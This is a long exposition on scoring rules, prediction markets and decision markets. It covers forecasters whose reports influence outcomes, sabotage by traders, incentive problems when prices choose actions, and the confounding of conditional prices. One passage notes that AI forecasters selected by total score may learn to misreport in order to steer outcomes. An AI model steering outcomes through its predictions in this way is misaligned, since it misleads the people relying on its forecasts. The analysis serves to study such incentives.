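Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule does not remove the temptation in general. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for every such rule and every fixed point strictly inside the range of possible forecasts, some reaction function makes another report score higher. That function can be gentle and have no other fixed points. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range.

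### How large the error can be

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p, when her report has no effect on the outcome. For a proper rule, G is convex. In the case of a yes-or-no event, a forecaster with belief q who reports p expects G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). Replacing q with f(p) and setting the derivative to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

at any optimal report between 0 and 1. The error is the forecaster's influence, f′, multiplied by a ratio that depends on the scoring rule. For the quadratic rule, the ratio is p − 1/2, so in the example the error is 0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053. With the logarithmic rule, her best report would be about 0.752 and the probability about 0.710.

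Oesterheld and colleagues' bound for any number of outcomes has the same form. The distance between the report and the resulting probabilities is at most the influence of the forecast times the steepness of G, divided by the curvature of G. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, an influence of at most 0.2 keeps the report within 0.1 of the resulting probability.

By the formula, the error is small if we choose G so that G′/G″ is small everywhere. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K, so a large enough K makes the error as small as we like. With K = 20, the best report in the example is 0.7125 and the resulting probability is 0.7025.

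Unfortunately, the stakes vary too widely to be practical. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to e^(Kp), so with K = 20 it is 28 times as high near 2/3 as near 1/2. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes K = 200, which raises the factor to about 3 × 10^14. A sponsor would have to offer a forecaster a fortune near 2/3 and practically nothing near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every scoring rule with such a small error has this defect, because the ratio of stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

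The exponential rule also favours one fixed point over the others. Because its G increases with p, a forecaster of bank runs would aim for the fixed point near 0.9. Reversing the rule, with G′(p) = −e^(−Kp), would make her aim for the one near 0.1. This is useful if the sponsor knows which outcome is better, but the forecaster is still choosing between outcomes to raise her score.

With three or more outcomes, even this impractical solution fails. Every proper scoring rule leaves some error, and when the forecast has little influence on the outcome, the smallest error bound that any such rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence.

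To see how large typical errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes with the quadratic rule. They drew 1,000 random linear reaction functions and dropped 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. In the other 948 runs, the mean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and the middle half fell between about 0.04 and 0.14. A distance of 0.10 could mean that the forecaster overstates one outcome by seven percentage points and understates another by seven. The reports were on average 0.15 from the fixed point.

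Few real forecasters have as much influence as the simulated ones. The published averages and regression line imply a mean influence of about 0.56, so on average a change in the forecast moved the actual probabilities by more than half as much in the most sensitive direction. The simulation shows that errors are common for very influential forecasters, but the formula above is a better guide for less influential ones.

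### Methods that lead to a fixed point

A forecaster who takes the outcome's probability as given when choosing her report will stop steering. Oesterheld and colleagues, writing with AI forecasters in mind, point out that ordinary training often works like this. After each outcome, the training procedure moves the forecast in the direction that would have improved its score on that outcome. Under the quadratic rule, the average move is proportional to f(p) − p, which is zero only at a fixed point. A procedure that tries different reports and keeps the one with the highest average score would end up at 0.767 instead. A training method that would not otherwise steer would also end up there if its designers chose its settings by comparing total scores.

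Minimizing regret can also lead a forecaster either to forecast accurately or to steer outcomes, depending on how regret is defined. One definition compares her with someone who knows the probabilities her forecasts produce but can't change them. Under some technical conditions, her regret per forecast then vanishes exactly when her average error does. If we instead compare her with someone whose forecasts would have had their own effects on outcomes, she has to learn to steer outcomes to keep her regret low.

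Markets can achieve something similar by dividing influence among many people. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits a forecast and is paid according to a proper scoring rule. The market's forecast is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. When a trader with weight w changes her forecast, the market's forecast moves by only w times as much, so her incentive to misreport is about w times that of a lone forecaster.

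With the same f as before, the quadratic rule and equally weighted traders, a single trader would forecast 0.767. Ten traders would each forecast 0.705, producing a probability of 0.701, and a hundred would be within 0.001 of the fixed point. The result resembles one by Moritz Hardt and others, who define a firm's *performative power* as how far it can change outcomes through its predictions. In their equilibrium, this power bounds how far the firm's action can be from the one it would choose if it took outcomes as given.

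One large trader makes the market's forecast inaccurate, but the other traders' forecasts can still be accurate. If one trader holds half the capital and many small traders hold the rest, she forecasts 0.725 and the market's forecast is 0.714, while the small traders all forecast 0.703, which is the actual probability. Anyone who noticed this could ignore the market and use the small traders' forecasts, but if enough people did so, the outcome would start to depend on those forecasts instead.

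In the model, everyone forecasts once, at the same time, knowing f and having no private information. Unlike the market maker described earlier, the model does not subtract the previous forecast's score from each trader's own. This subtraction matters to a trader who can influence the outcome, because changing the outcome also changes the score subtracted from hers. Oesterheld and colleagues say, incorrectly, that it makes no difference. Suppose traders take turns under the quadratic rule, each assuming that hers will be the final price. From 0.5, the first moves the price to 0.767, the next to 0.678, and the next to 0.707, and it gradually approaches 0.7. Once it is there, nobody can gain by moving it. This depends on f having a modest slope, however. If a change in the price moved the probability by more than half the size of that change, a trader could profit by pushing the price away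 from the fixed point.

This doesn't determine which fixed point a market will reach. In the bank-run example, small traders could settle near 0.1 or near 0.9, and in either case each would be right to go along with the others. When the board's threshold leaves no fixed point, small traders can't create one.

### Traders who act on the outcome

Some traders can change the outcome directly, not only through other people's reactions to the price. An employee might sell 100 contracts that each pay 1 if her own project succeeds. If slacking would lower the chance of success by 0.3, she expects to gain 30 on the contracts by slacking. She will work hard only if doing so is worth more than 30 to her apart from the contracts.

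With a market maker, the temptation to sabotage a project is greater when the project is going well. Suppose a trader can make the project fail, and the market uses a logarithmic market maker with b = 100. If the price of failure is 0.5, she can earn up to 100 × ln 2, or about 69, by buying contracts on failure and then causing it. If traders expect success and the price of failure is only 0.2, she can earn up to about 161. The sponsor can reduce both amounts by choosing a smaller b, but each trade then moves the price more.

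Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, studied two employees, Alice and Bob, who choose high or low effort each week and then trade on whether their project will succeed. They always work hard if high effort brings them a net reward within a certain range, and always slack if it has a net cost within a certain range. In both cases they report truthfully and choose the same effort as they would have without the market. These results don't cover rewards or costs outside those ranges, and when effort has neither a cost nor a reward, the market may distort both their work and their reports.

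This is reassuring for a company whose bonuses are large compared with the market's prizes. However, the proofs cover only two employees over two or four rounds. They also assume that each employee believes the other isn't planning ahead, and that the project's chances depend only on the two employees' effort. Bonuses wouldn't deter an outsider who could ruin the project and doesn't care about its success, because the outsider doesn't receive one.

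Di and colleagues also review other remedies. In 2009, Shi, Conitzer and Guo designed payments that never reward a participant for harming the sponsor, but the subsidy required grows in proportion to the number of participants. In 2014, Huang and Shoham proposed limits on trades, which reduce what a saboteur can earn but may also stop an honest trader from revealing everything she knows.

Expectations about tampering can involve a fixed point too. If traders think somebody may tamper with the result, they allow for it in the price, and the price affects whether tampering is profitable. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) therefore looks for a probability of tampering that matches what traders expect. It discards unstable solutions, as one would discard the 0.6 in the bank-run example, and uses the smallest stable one. That choice is convenient, but it is also the most optimistic.

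The US Congress stopped a proposed market on terrorism partly because members worried that terrorists could profit from their own attacks. Di and colleagues wrote that the general argument behind this worry was valid in theory but that nobody had yet shown it to matter in practice.

### Whether published odds change behaviour

How much this matters depends on the slope of f, for which there is little direct evidence. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, cites Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), who found that the effects of public forecasts on behaviour are mixed, depend on the context and are often overstated. He suggests that odds matter more to donors, journalists and party officials than to ordinary voters, because each of these groups is trying to guess what the others will do.

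His main example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Polymarket's price for a withdrawal reportedly rose from about 19% before the June debate to about 50% the next day, and people in politics talked about both the odds and the debate. Nechepurenko does not claim that the market caused the panic. Since these people had all watched the debate too, we can't tell from this episode how much the market contributed.

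Nechepurenko also proposes an index of how strongly a price movement should influence people. It gives more weight to movements that last, that most traders agree on and that don't come from a few large accounts. After the debate, Donald Trump's price rose by 11 points, but only two points remained four hours later. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, it rose by nearly 11 points and stayed there, so the index is much higher for that movement. The idea is plausible, but Nechepurenko had no figures for the concentration of traders and assumed a moderate value. He also did not compare the index with what donors or voters did afterwards.

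Experiments with polls are more informative about cause and effect. In a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often talked to others about how they would vote. But polls measure a candidate's support, while market prices estimate the chance of winning. A candidate with 48% support may have only a 20% chance of winning, and readers who confuse the two numbers could react much more strongly to the odds.

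One could measure the slope of f directly by changing prices at random and recording the outcomes. Rasooly and Rozzi changed prices at random on Manifold, but they studied how long the changes lasted, not whether they altered the outcomes. Their 817 markets would probably have been too few to tell. If f had a slope of 0.2 and the ten-point gap between raised and lowered prices had never closed, the share of markets resolving YES would have differed between the two groups by only two percentage points. With about 270 markets in each group, chance would typically produce a difference of about four points. Reducing that to one point would take about 5,000 markets per group, and all of them would have to be on events that people who see the price can influence.

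## Incentives when prices choose the action

Suppose a company can launch only one of two products, A or B. It uses a decision market with the MAX rule, so it launches whichever has the higher price. If it launches A, it never learns whether B would have succeeded, so it can't score the forecasts for B.

A trader who can influence the choice also influences which forecasts the company will check. This gives her a reason to favour the product on which she expects to earn the most, even if another product is better. The problem would remain even if traders knew exactly what each launch would cause, so it is separate from whether conditional prices reveal causes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, credit Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with first showing, in 2010, that Hanson's design does not reward accuracy the way a prediction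 market does.

### One expert under the highest-price rule

Suppose the company asks a single expert for both probabilities, launches the product with the higher probability, and scores only her forecast for that product. She believes that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.05. If she reports these beliefs, the company launches A, and her expected log loss under the logarithmic rule is 0.67. If she instead reports 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, the company launches B, and her expected log loss is 0.20 because she is nearly certain that B will fail.

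Some scoring rules remove this temptation. For example, the company could pay 2r − r² if the launched product succeeds and −r² if it fails, where r is her reported probability of success for that product. If she believes the probability is p, her expected payment is 2pr − r², which reaches its maximum of p² when r = p. She now expects 0.36 if the company launches A and 0.0025 if it launches B, so she wants it to launch the better product.

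Othman and Sandholm called such rules quasi-strictly proper. The company launches the product she thinks is better and learns her true probability for it, but she can report any lower number for the other product without reducing her payment. No payment rule can do better if the company always launches the product with the higher forecast, because the forecast for the other product is never tested. This limitation hardly matters to a company that only wants to choose the better product.

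### Why the same rule fails in a market

A market pays each trader only for the change in score. If she believes p and moves the price from c to p, the rule above gives her an expected profit of

p² − (2pc − c²) = (p − c)².

The single expert wanted the product with the highest p. The trader wants the one whose price was furthest from her belief.

Other strictly proper rules have the same defect. Suppose a trader thinks that A's price is right and B's is wrong, but that B is still the worse product. If she is honest, the company launches A and she earns nothing. She can instead set B's price to her true belief and push A's price below it. The company then launches B and pays her for the correction, while the A market refunds her, so lying about A costs her nothing. Othman and Sandholm concluded that no scoring rule can reliably reward honest trading under the highest-price rule, even if each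 trader considers only her current trade.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of being profitable and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she honestly lowers solar's chance to 1/3, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If she also lowers wind's chance to 0, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic rule.

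### A profitable exaggeration

A trader can also get the worse product launched by praising it too highly. Suppose A's price is 0.9 and B's is 0.1, while the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1, a trader who raises B to 0.8 earns nothing, because the company still launches A. If she raises it to 0.91, the company launches B, and she expects to earn

0.8 × ln(0.91/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.09/0.9) = 1.31.

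The chance of a successful launch falls from 0.9 to 0.8. With b = 100, she expects to earn 131. If a success is worth 10 million to the company, her trade costs the company an expected 1 million.

She would earn slightly more, 1.36, by setting B to 0.8 and pushing A down to 0.79, but only if nobody trades after her. The next informed trader could raise A back to 0.9, get A launched and expect to earn 0.04.

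The exaggeration is harder to undo. A later trader who lowers B from 0.91 to 0.8 earns nothing, because the company then launches A and cancels all trades on B. She can earn 0.01 by lowering B only to 0.901, which keeps it just ahead of A. She would gain from restoring the better choice only if she had some reason to care about the launch itself. A large shareholder, for example, could raise A to 0.92 at an expected cost of only 0.0025. A decision market may therefore work better than the theorem suggests, but this relies on some traders wanting the company to do well.

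### Actions that nobody tests

Exaggerating B's chances at least gets B tried, but an underpriced product may never be launched. Suppose A's price of 0.6 is correct, B's price is 0.4, and three traders each have independent evidence that would raise B's probability of success from 0.4 to 0.5. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so all three together would raise the probability to 0.69, above A's 0.6.

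A trader acting alone earns nothing by moving B's price to 0.5, because the company would still launch A. If she exaggerates and moves it to 0.61, she expects, on her own evidence, to lose 0.004. If all three traded honestly in turn, the company would launch B and each could expect a profit. But if trading costs anything and each doubts that the others will follow, B's price stays at 0.4 and the company launches the worse product.

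Experience won't correct this mistake. If the company makes a similar choice every year, A will succeed about 60% of the time, matching its price, and B will never be tried, so no outcome can show that its price is wrong. Machine learning researchers call such choices bandit problems, after a gambler who must decide how often to try slot machines that look unpromising. Solutions to these problems usually involve some experimentation.

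### Random choice and scaled payments

Chen and colleagues propose that the company give every action some chance and divide the payments by that chance. Let φ_a be the probability with which the company launches product a after seeing the final prices. If it launches a, each trade in that market pays the usual change in score divided by φ_a, and the company cancels trades in the other markets. A trader's expected payment is then

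Σ φ_a × (1/φ_a) × E_a = Σ E_a,

where E_a is the change in score she would expect if the company were certain to launch a. The probabilities cancel. She expects the same payment as she would from a separate prediction market for each product, so she cannot gain by influencing the choice.

In the earlier example, suppose the company launches the product with the higher price with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. If a trader honestly raises B's price from 0.1 to 0.8, B has a 5% chance of being launched, and the company divides her payment by 0.05 if it launches B. She gains 41.6 if B is launched and succeeds, loses 30.1 if B is launched and fails, and receives nothing if B is not launched. Her expected profit is 1.36. If she raises B's price to 0.91 instead, the company will probably launch B, but it will then divide her payment by 0.95, and her expected profit is only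 1.31.

The paper compares the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question she is unlikely to mark, unless she gives it correspondingly more weight when she does mark it.

Dividing by the probability works only if no probability is zero, and Chen and colleagues proved that no other payment formula avoids this requirement. Suppose that at some final prices the company would never launch B, and that two traders agree about A but disagree about B. Since neither will see B's outcome, any report has the same expected payment for both. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can be honest for at most one. There are exceptions with a single expert, but every forecast that lets the company rule out an action is arbitrarily close to one that does not.

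The company does not have to announce the probabilities in advance. It can look at the final prices before setting them, as long as traders trust it to give every action some chance of being chosen and to scale the payments accordingly.

The theorem covers only the incentive on each trade considered separately, so a trader who can trade again later may still bluff, as in an ordinary prediction market. If what traders know about one product is independent of the other product, the convergence results for prediction markets, including Ostrovsky's, also hold here. Chen and colleagues did not resolve what happens when the same evidence, such as a forecast of consumer spending, is relevant to both products.

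### What randomising costs

The most visible drawback is that the company sometimes launches the product it considers worse. In the example, a 5% chance of launching B instead of A lowers the probability of success by only half a percentage point. The same chance would be much harder to accept if B were a drug that might kill people.

Scaled payments also increase the sponsor's possible loss. With b = 100, the logarithmic market maker's maximum loss rises from 69.3 to 69.3/0.05 = 1,386 if the company takes an action that had a probability of 0.05. The expected loss does not rise, because the action's probability cancels the scaling for the sponsor too, but the sponsor must be able to pay the larger amount.

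In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues show that the possible loss has no upper limit if some action's probability can come arbitrarily close to zero. They also give a formula for the lowest probability that a sponsor with a fixed budget can afford to give each action. It is the most the sponsor could owe for that action before scaling, divided by the budget.

Suppose both markets start at 0.5 with b = 100 and finish at 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. Before scaling, the sponsor could owe 58.8 on A or 47.0 on B. With a budget of 1,000, the company must choose B with probability at least 4.7%, so it can launch A with probability up to 95.3%. With a budget of 200, the minimum probability for B rises to 23.5%. A budget of 100 isn't enough for any choice of probabilities, since the minimums for A and B add up to more than 100%.

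The sponsor could reduce b instead. With b = 5, the possible loss at a probability of 0.05 is back to 69.3. But a trader who correctly moves a price from 0.5 to 0.8 then expects to earn about 1 instead of 19, which may not be worth her time.

Traders face more risk too. The standard deviation of profit for the trader who corrected B from 0.1 to 0.8 with b = 1 is 8.7, compared with 1.4 in an ordinary prediction market. With b = 100, she could lose about 3,000 on a trade with an expected profit of 136. The incentive proofs assume that traders care only about expected profit, but a cautious trader would bet less on unlikely actions, or not at all.

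Wang and Pfeiffer designed a version in which people buy and sell contracts instead of submitting forecasts. It has the same expected payoffs as the scoring version, though actual payoffs may be distributed differently. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, adds insurance that moves the market creator's risk to a third party who cares only about expected profit. This could help a small sponsor, but the insurer would still need enough money to cover rare large payments.

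The hardest part may be convincing traders that the company will really randomise. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who is choosing between two developers and would sometimes have to hire the one she expects to be slower, which they call "simply not credible behavior". If traders suspect that she will redraw the lottery until her favourite wins, they again have a reason to manipulate the prices.

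Randomising seems better suited to frequent small decisions than to rare large ones. People testing page designs for a website may want to try unpopular options anyway, and an occasional bad design does little harm. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated repeated choices of this kind, using scaled payments to train agents that each had part of the relevant information.

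### Paying for a recommendation

A company that can't accept random choices could ask one expert which product to launch, instead of asking for forecasts of every action, and give her, say, 1% of the profit. Her interests then match the company's, and the company can always follow her advice.

Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring rule can secure honest recommendations if and only if the company's preferences fit a convex function of the outcome probabilities. Every company that maximises expected profit meets this condition. A committee that would rather toss a coin between two candidates than appoint either, for example, does not.

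The company may also want to know how well the recommended product is likely to do. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer characterise the payments that lead an expert to give an honest recommendation and forecast. All of them amount to giving or selling shares in the project to the expert.

The earlier rule, which paid 2r − r² for success and −r² for failure, is an example. An expert who reports r in effect buys 2r contracts on success for a total of r². The price rises as she buys, and is always half the number of contracts she holds. If she believes 0.6, she stops at 1.2 contracts, when the price reaches 0.6, and so reveals her belief. She pays 0.36 for contracts she values at 0.72. A better project would earn her more, so she also has a reason to recommend the best one.

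Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if a payment rule always leads the expert to recommend the best action, it can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected value, but not about anything else in the forecast of its outcome. For example, suppose one project is equally likely to earn 0 or 2 million, while another is certain to earn 0.5 million. If the company uses the quadratic rule to reward an accurate forecast of the whole range of profits, an honest expert expects a score of 0.5 for the first project and 1 for the second. She will recommend the second because it is easier to forecast, although it earns half as much on average.

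The analysis also extends to several experts, assuming that they start from a common prior and that each one's evidence could still change the conclusion in any way. No expert may then profit if the project fails, so the company has to forbid short-selling. An expert's pay also can't depend on how much she changed the company's mind. If two possible pieces of evidence would lead her to the same expected values, she must expect the same payment for either, even if one would overturn the decision and the other would add nothing.

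Handing out shares to experts gives up one of the best features of prediction markets, which is that a trader who merely agrees with the price earns nothing. The company will pay some people who know nothing useful. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's pay in advance according to how valuable her information is likely to be, which requires the company to judge her expertise itself.

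Their example of a scheme for several experts also requires a lot from each participant, who must report her private evidence and state what she would recommend for every combination of evidence the others might have. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but it would probably be slow.

### Forecasting a signal instead of the outcome

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a way for the company to use several forecasters and still always choose the action that looks best. The company scores the forecasts on something it can observe whichever action it takes.

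Suppose the company has privately run a consumer test on one of the products. The test is positive with probability 2/3 if the product would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. Traders forecast the test result for each product without knowing the actual result. The company pays them according to the result, then uses the result and their forecasts to choose a product. Their pay doesn't depend on the launch, so they have no reason to influence it.

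The traders' own signals are equally reliable, and independent of the company's test once we know whether the product would succeed. A trader who starts at 0.5 and sees a positive signal believes that the product will succeed with probability 2/3. She should forecast a positive test with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 0.56. (The paper's worked example has 0.67 here, which is the probability of success, not of a positive signal.)

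Scoring her on a noisy test gives her weaker incentives than scoring her on the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1, she expects to earn 0.006 by moving the forecast of the test from 0.5 to 5/9. If the company could score her on the product's success, she would expect to earn about nine times as much by moving the forecast of success from 0.5 to 2/3. The sponsor can make up the difference by raising the stakes.

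Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the scheme with three learning agents and two actions. After about five million steps, the decisions were as good as those of a Bayesian who could see every signal. The simulated company still chose at random while it learned to use the forecasts, but a company that already knew how to use them would not need to choose at random.

If the company has no signal of its own, it can get one from an adviser in exchange for a share of the profit. It can also question two people separately and pay them for agreeing, with a penalty if they seem to agree regardless of what they have seen. Both versions fail if the people supplying the signal collude with the forecasters.

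The assumption of independent signals seems hard to satisfy inside a single company. If the traders and the test both relied on the same unrepresentative customers, traders would earn money by predicting the test's errors. They would also earn nothing for information about factors that affect the product's success but not the test.

### Setting two forecasters against each other

In Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two competing forecasters report probabilities for both products. Each receives her own score for the launched product minus her rival's. The two payments sum to zero, so the company pays nothing overall.

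Suppose both forecasters know that the true probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. If her rival is honest, a forecaster can't expect a profit on either product, because no report has a higher expected score than the truth. Under the logarithmic rule, she would expect to lose 0.14 by reporting 0.95 for B to get it launched. She therefore has nothing to gain by influencing which product the company launches, so the company can always launch the one with the higher forecast.

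This argument requires the forecasters to have the same information. If an honest but badly informed rival reports 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the better-informed forecaster can report 0.91 for B and expect to earn 1.31, as in the market. Competition can keep well-informed advisers honest, but it doesn't replace a market that has to combine evidence held by different people.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

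All these schemes can fail if the expert has her own reasons to prefer one action. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall otherwise. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecaster reports a probability of rain of at least 0.4, and the rental is worth 0.05 to the forecaster. She pays him by the quadratic rule, so if he believes the probability is p, reporting 0.4 instead lowers his expected payment by (0.4 − p)². He will therefore report 0.4 whenever p is between about 0.18 and 0.4.

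Boutilier proposes deducting 0.05 from the expert's payment whenever the mayor rents the hall. The deduction cancels the expert's private benefit and leaves him with an ordinary proper score. Boutilier proved that any payment that ensures honesty must have this form, a proper score minus whatever the chosen decision is worth to the expert. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, because she can announce the score and promise to make the right deduction afterwards.

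The forecaster may still prefer to say nothing if he thinks the mayor would rent the hall without his forecast. To ensure that he takes part, she must pay him enough that he never expects to do worse than under his favourite decision. This can be expensive when his stake is large and conflicts with her aims. She would do better to consult someone whose stake is small or whose interests are similar to her own.

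The mayor also has to know how much he stands to gain, but a small mistake does limited harm. If she deducts 0.04 instead of 0.05, he will misreport only when his belief is less than 0.1 below the threshold. In that range she loses little, because the two venues are almost equally good for her. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind for experts whose interests are only roughly known.

In this model the mayor's decision doesn't affect the weather, so she can always score the forecast. The model alone doesn't help a company that never sees how an unlaunched product would have done. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, address both problems at once, for a group whose members have private preferences about a project and information about its effects on outsiders.

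In the first stage, members forecast each project's effects on outsiders in a prediction market or a similar betting scheme. In the second, they buy votes, and the cost rises with the square of the number of votes. The mechanism adds artificial voters to represent the forecast effects, then chooses a project at random, giving projects with more votes a higher probability.

Since every project has some chance of being chosen, the mechanism can divide the forecasters' payments by the chosen project's probability of selection. Members therefore can't increase their expected forecasting profits by voting for a particular project. They can still misreport their forecasts to influence the decision, but in a large enough market most would lose more by doing so than they could gain.

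For two projects, Monroe and Waggoner prove that welfare in any equilibrium falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction proportional to T^(−2/5). T is the total welfare from the best project divided by the largest value that any one member places on a project. If T grows 32-fold, the bound on the shortfall drops to a quarter of its previous size. The guarantee is strongest for large groups in which nobody has an outsized stake, and weak for a small board with one member whose job depends on the vote. It also requires the mechanism to have some information about the members' preferences, which it needs to set the artificial voters' votes sensibly.

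## Whether a conditional price shows the effect of an action

Even when no trader tries to influence a choice, a conditional price can fail to show the effect of an action. Boards tend to replace chief executives when a company is in trouble. Replacement is therefore a sign of trouble, and shares may be cheap in the market conditional on it even if a new chief executive would help. People have raised this objection to futarchy, Robin Hanson's plan for governing by decision markets, almost since he proposed it.

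### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, argues that democracies often fail to pool information, while speculative markets do it well. He therefore proposes that voters say what they want and that their elected representatives oversee an official measure of national welfare, calculated after the fact. Speculators would say which policies they expect to raise it.

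For each proposed policy, people would bet on later welfare in two markets, one conditional on adopting the policy and one conditional on rejecting it. If the market price of welfare were 104 given adoption and 101 given rejection, the government would adopt the policy. Smaller organisations could do the same. Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with Hanson (2014) give the example of an aid organisation that funds whichever projects, such as water purification, have the largest predicted effect on a region's death rate.

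Statisticians write P(Y | A) for the probability of an outcome Y given that somebody takes action A, and P(Y | do(A)) for the probability of Y if we intervene to make A happen. A decision-maker usually needs P(Y | do(A)), but a conditional contract rewards good estimates of P(Y | A), because its trades count only if A happens.

### How the two probabilities come apart

Hanson's *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, already describes the problem and calls it decision selection bias. It arises if traders think the decision-maker will use information that the traders don't have.

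Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company's new product is a failure. If it is, the company's shares will be worth 100 if the board replaces the chief executive and 95 if it keeps her. If the product is a success, they will be worth 118 if the board replaces her and 120 if it keeps her. The board knows which is the case, so it replaces her only if the product has failed. The price conditional on replacing her is therefore 100, and the price conditional on keeping her is 120. Yet given only what the traders know, the expected share value is higher if the board replaces her (103.6) than if it keeps her (100).

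The best-known early statement of the problem in full generality came from a forum user, Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. He imagined a market on whether electing Hillary Clinton instead of Jeb Bush in 2016 would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and the choice of president makes no difference in any of them:

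| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power | 2 states, 1 with an attack | 2 states, 1 with an attack |
| A rival overthrows him | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |

An attack occurs in two of the seven states, so its probability is 2/7 whomever the voters elect. But it occurs in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so the conditional prices are 1/3 and 1/4. A voter who mistook these prices for the effects of electing each candidate would choose Bush. The gap between the prices depends on when people trade. As a reader of the post noticed, if everyone learned Kim's fate before the election and traded again, the two prices would be equal, at 1/2 if he had survived and 0 if he had not. The gap doesn't depend on anyone having secret information when they trade, since all the traders know everything in the table.

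Statisticians handle this by controlling for the common cause. Separate markets for each of Kim's possible fates would give 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7 for either candidate. But ten such yes-or-no causes would require markets on 1,024 combinations for each candidate, and people would disagree about which causes to include.

The blogger Dynomight made the comparison with statistics explicit in the 2022 post *Prediction market does not imply causation*. One example was a play-money market that put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, against an implied 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone could lead to escalation, but declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to send tanks as well. The prices alone can't separate these explanations. A 2024 forum post, *Conditional prediction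 markets are evidential, not causal*, makes the same point in its title.

### Letting the market decide

Anders_H thought the one certain remedy, at least in theory, was for the authorities to promise to choose the president based only on the market's prices. Nothing else could then influence both the choice and the outcome.

Dynomight returned to the subject in 2025 and argued that this is not enough. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 60% of the time, so a trader puts the chance of heads at 40%. An organiser will flip the coin only if the price of "heads" closes above 0.5, and will otherwise refund the bets. If other traders may work out which coin it is before the market closes, the trader can reasonably pay more than 0.4, because her bet will probably be refunded if it is the 20% coin and stand if it is the 60% coin.

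A reader replied that this reasoning works only if her own purchase doesn't cause the flip. If everyone else is as ignorant as she is and her order pushes the closing price above 0.5, she will own a contract worth 0.4. So the argument shows that early prices can be wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that the market will choose badly.

### Two coins

Dynomight's main example, slightly adapted here, supplies the rest. An organiser must flip one of two coins and wants heads. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.60. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands heads, with probability 0.59, or never does. The organiser records the prices at noon and plans to flip the coin with the higher price that evening. There is a 0.1 chance that B's type becomes public during the afternoon, in which case the organiser will use the news. If B has the higher price at noon, the possibilities are:

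| Afternoon news | Probability | Coin the organiser flips | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always lands heads | 0.059 | B | 1 |
| B never lands heads | 0.041 | A | 0.60 |
| None | 0.900 | B | 0.59 |

A bet on B stands unless the news is bad, so it stands with probability 1 − 0.041 = 0.959. B is the always-heads coin with probability 0.59, and in all of those cases the organiser flips it. A trader at noon therefore values a contract on B at

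0.59/(1 − 0.041) = 0.615.

This is above A's 0.60, so B becomes the default choice although A is the better coin. No trader has made a mistake. The refund protects traders in some cases where B is bad, but it doesn't protect the organiser.

Now suppose the organiser uses the prices just before the flip instead. If no news has come out by then, a trader expects none, so she pays 0.59 for B, and the organiser correctly flips A. The noon price of B would be even more misleading under this rule, but nobody would act on it. The organiser would flip B only after learning that it always lands heads, so a trader at noon would pay almost 1 for B.

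The error can therefore occur only if some information arrives between the trade and the decision, or if only the decision-maker has it. If there is a 0.1 chance that the organiser has privately tested the coin, traders will value B at 0.615 right up to the flip, by the same calculation.

With B as the default, the overall chance of heads is 0.615. Making A the default and switching to B if the afternoon's news is good would raise it to 0.624. The error therefore lowers the chance of heads by 0.9 percentage points, which is small because the coins are nearly equal. When the choice is between a coin with known odds and an all-or-nothing coin, such an error can lower the chance by at most about nine points. The loss is close to that limit when A lands heads 62% of the time, B has a 38% chance of being the good type, and there is a 62% chance that B's type becomes public.

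### What the impossibility theorem covers

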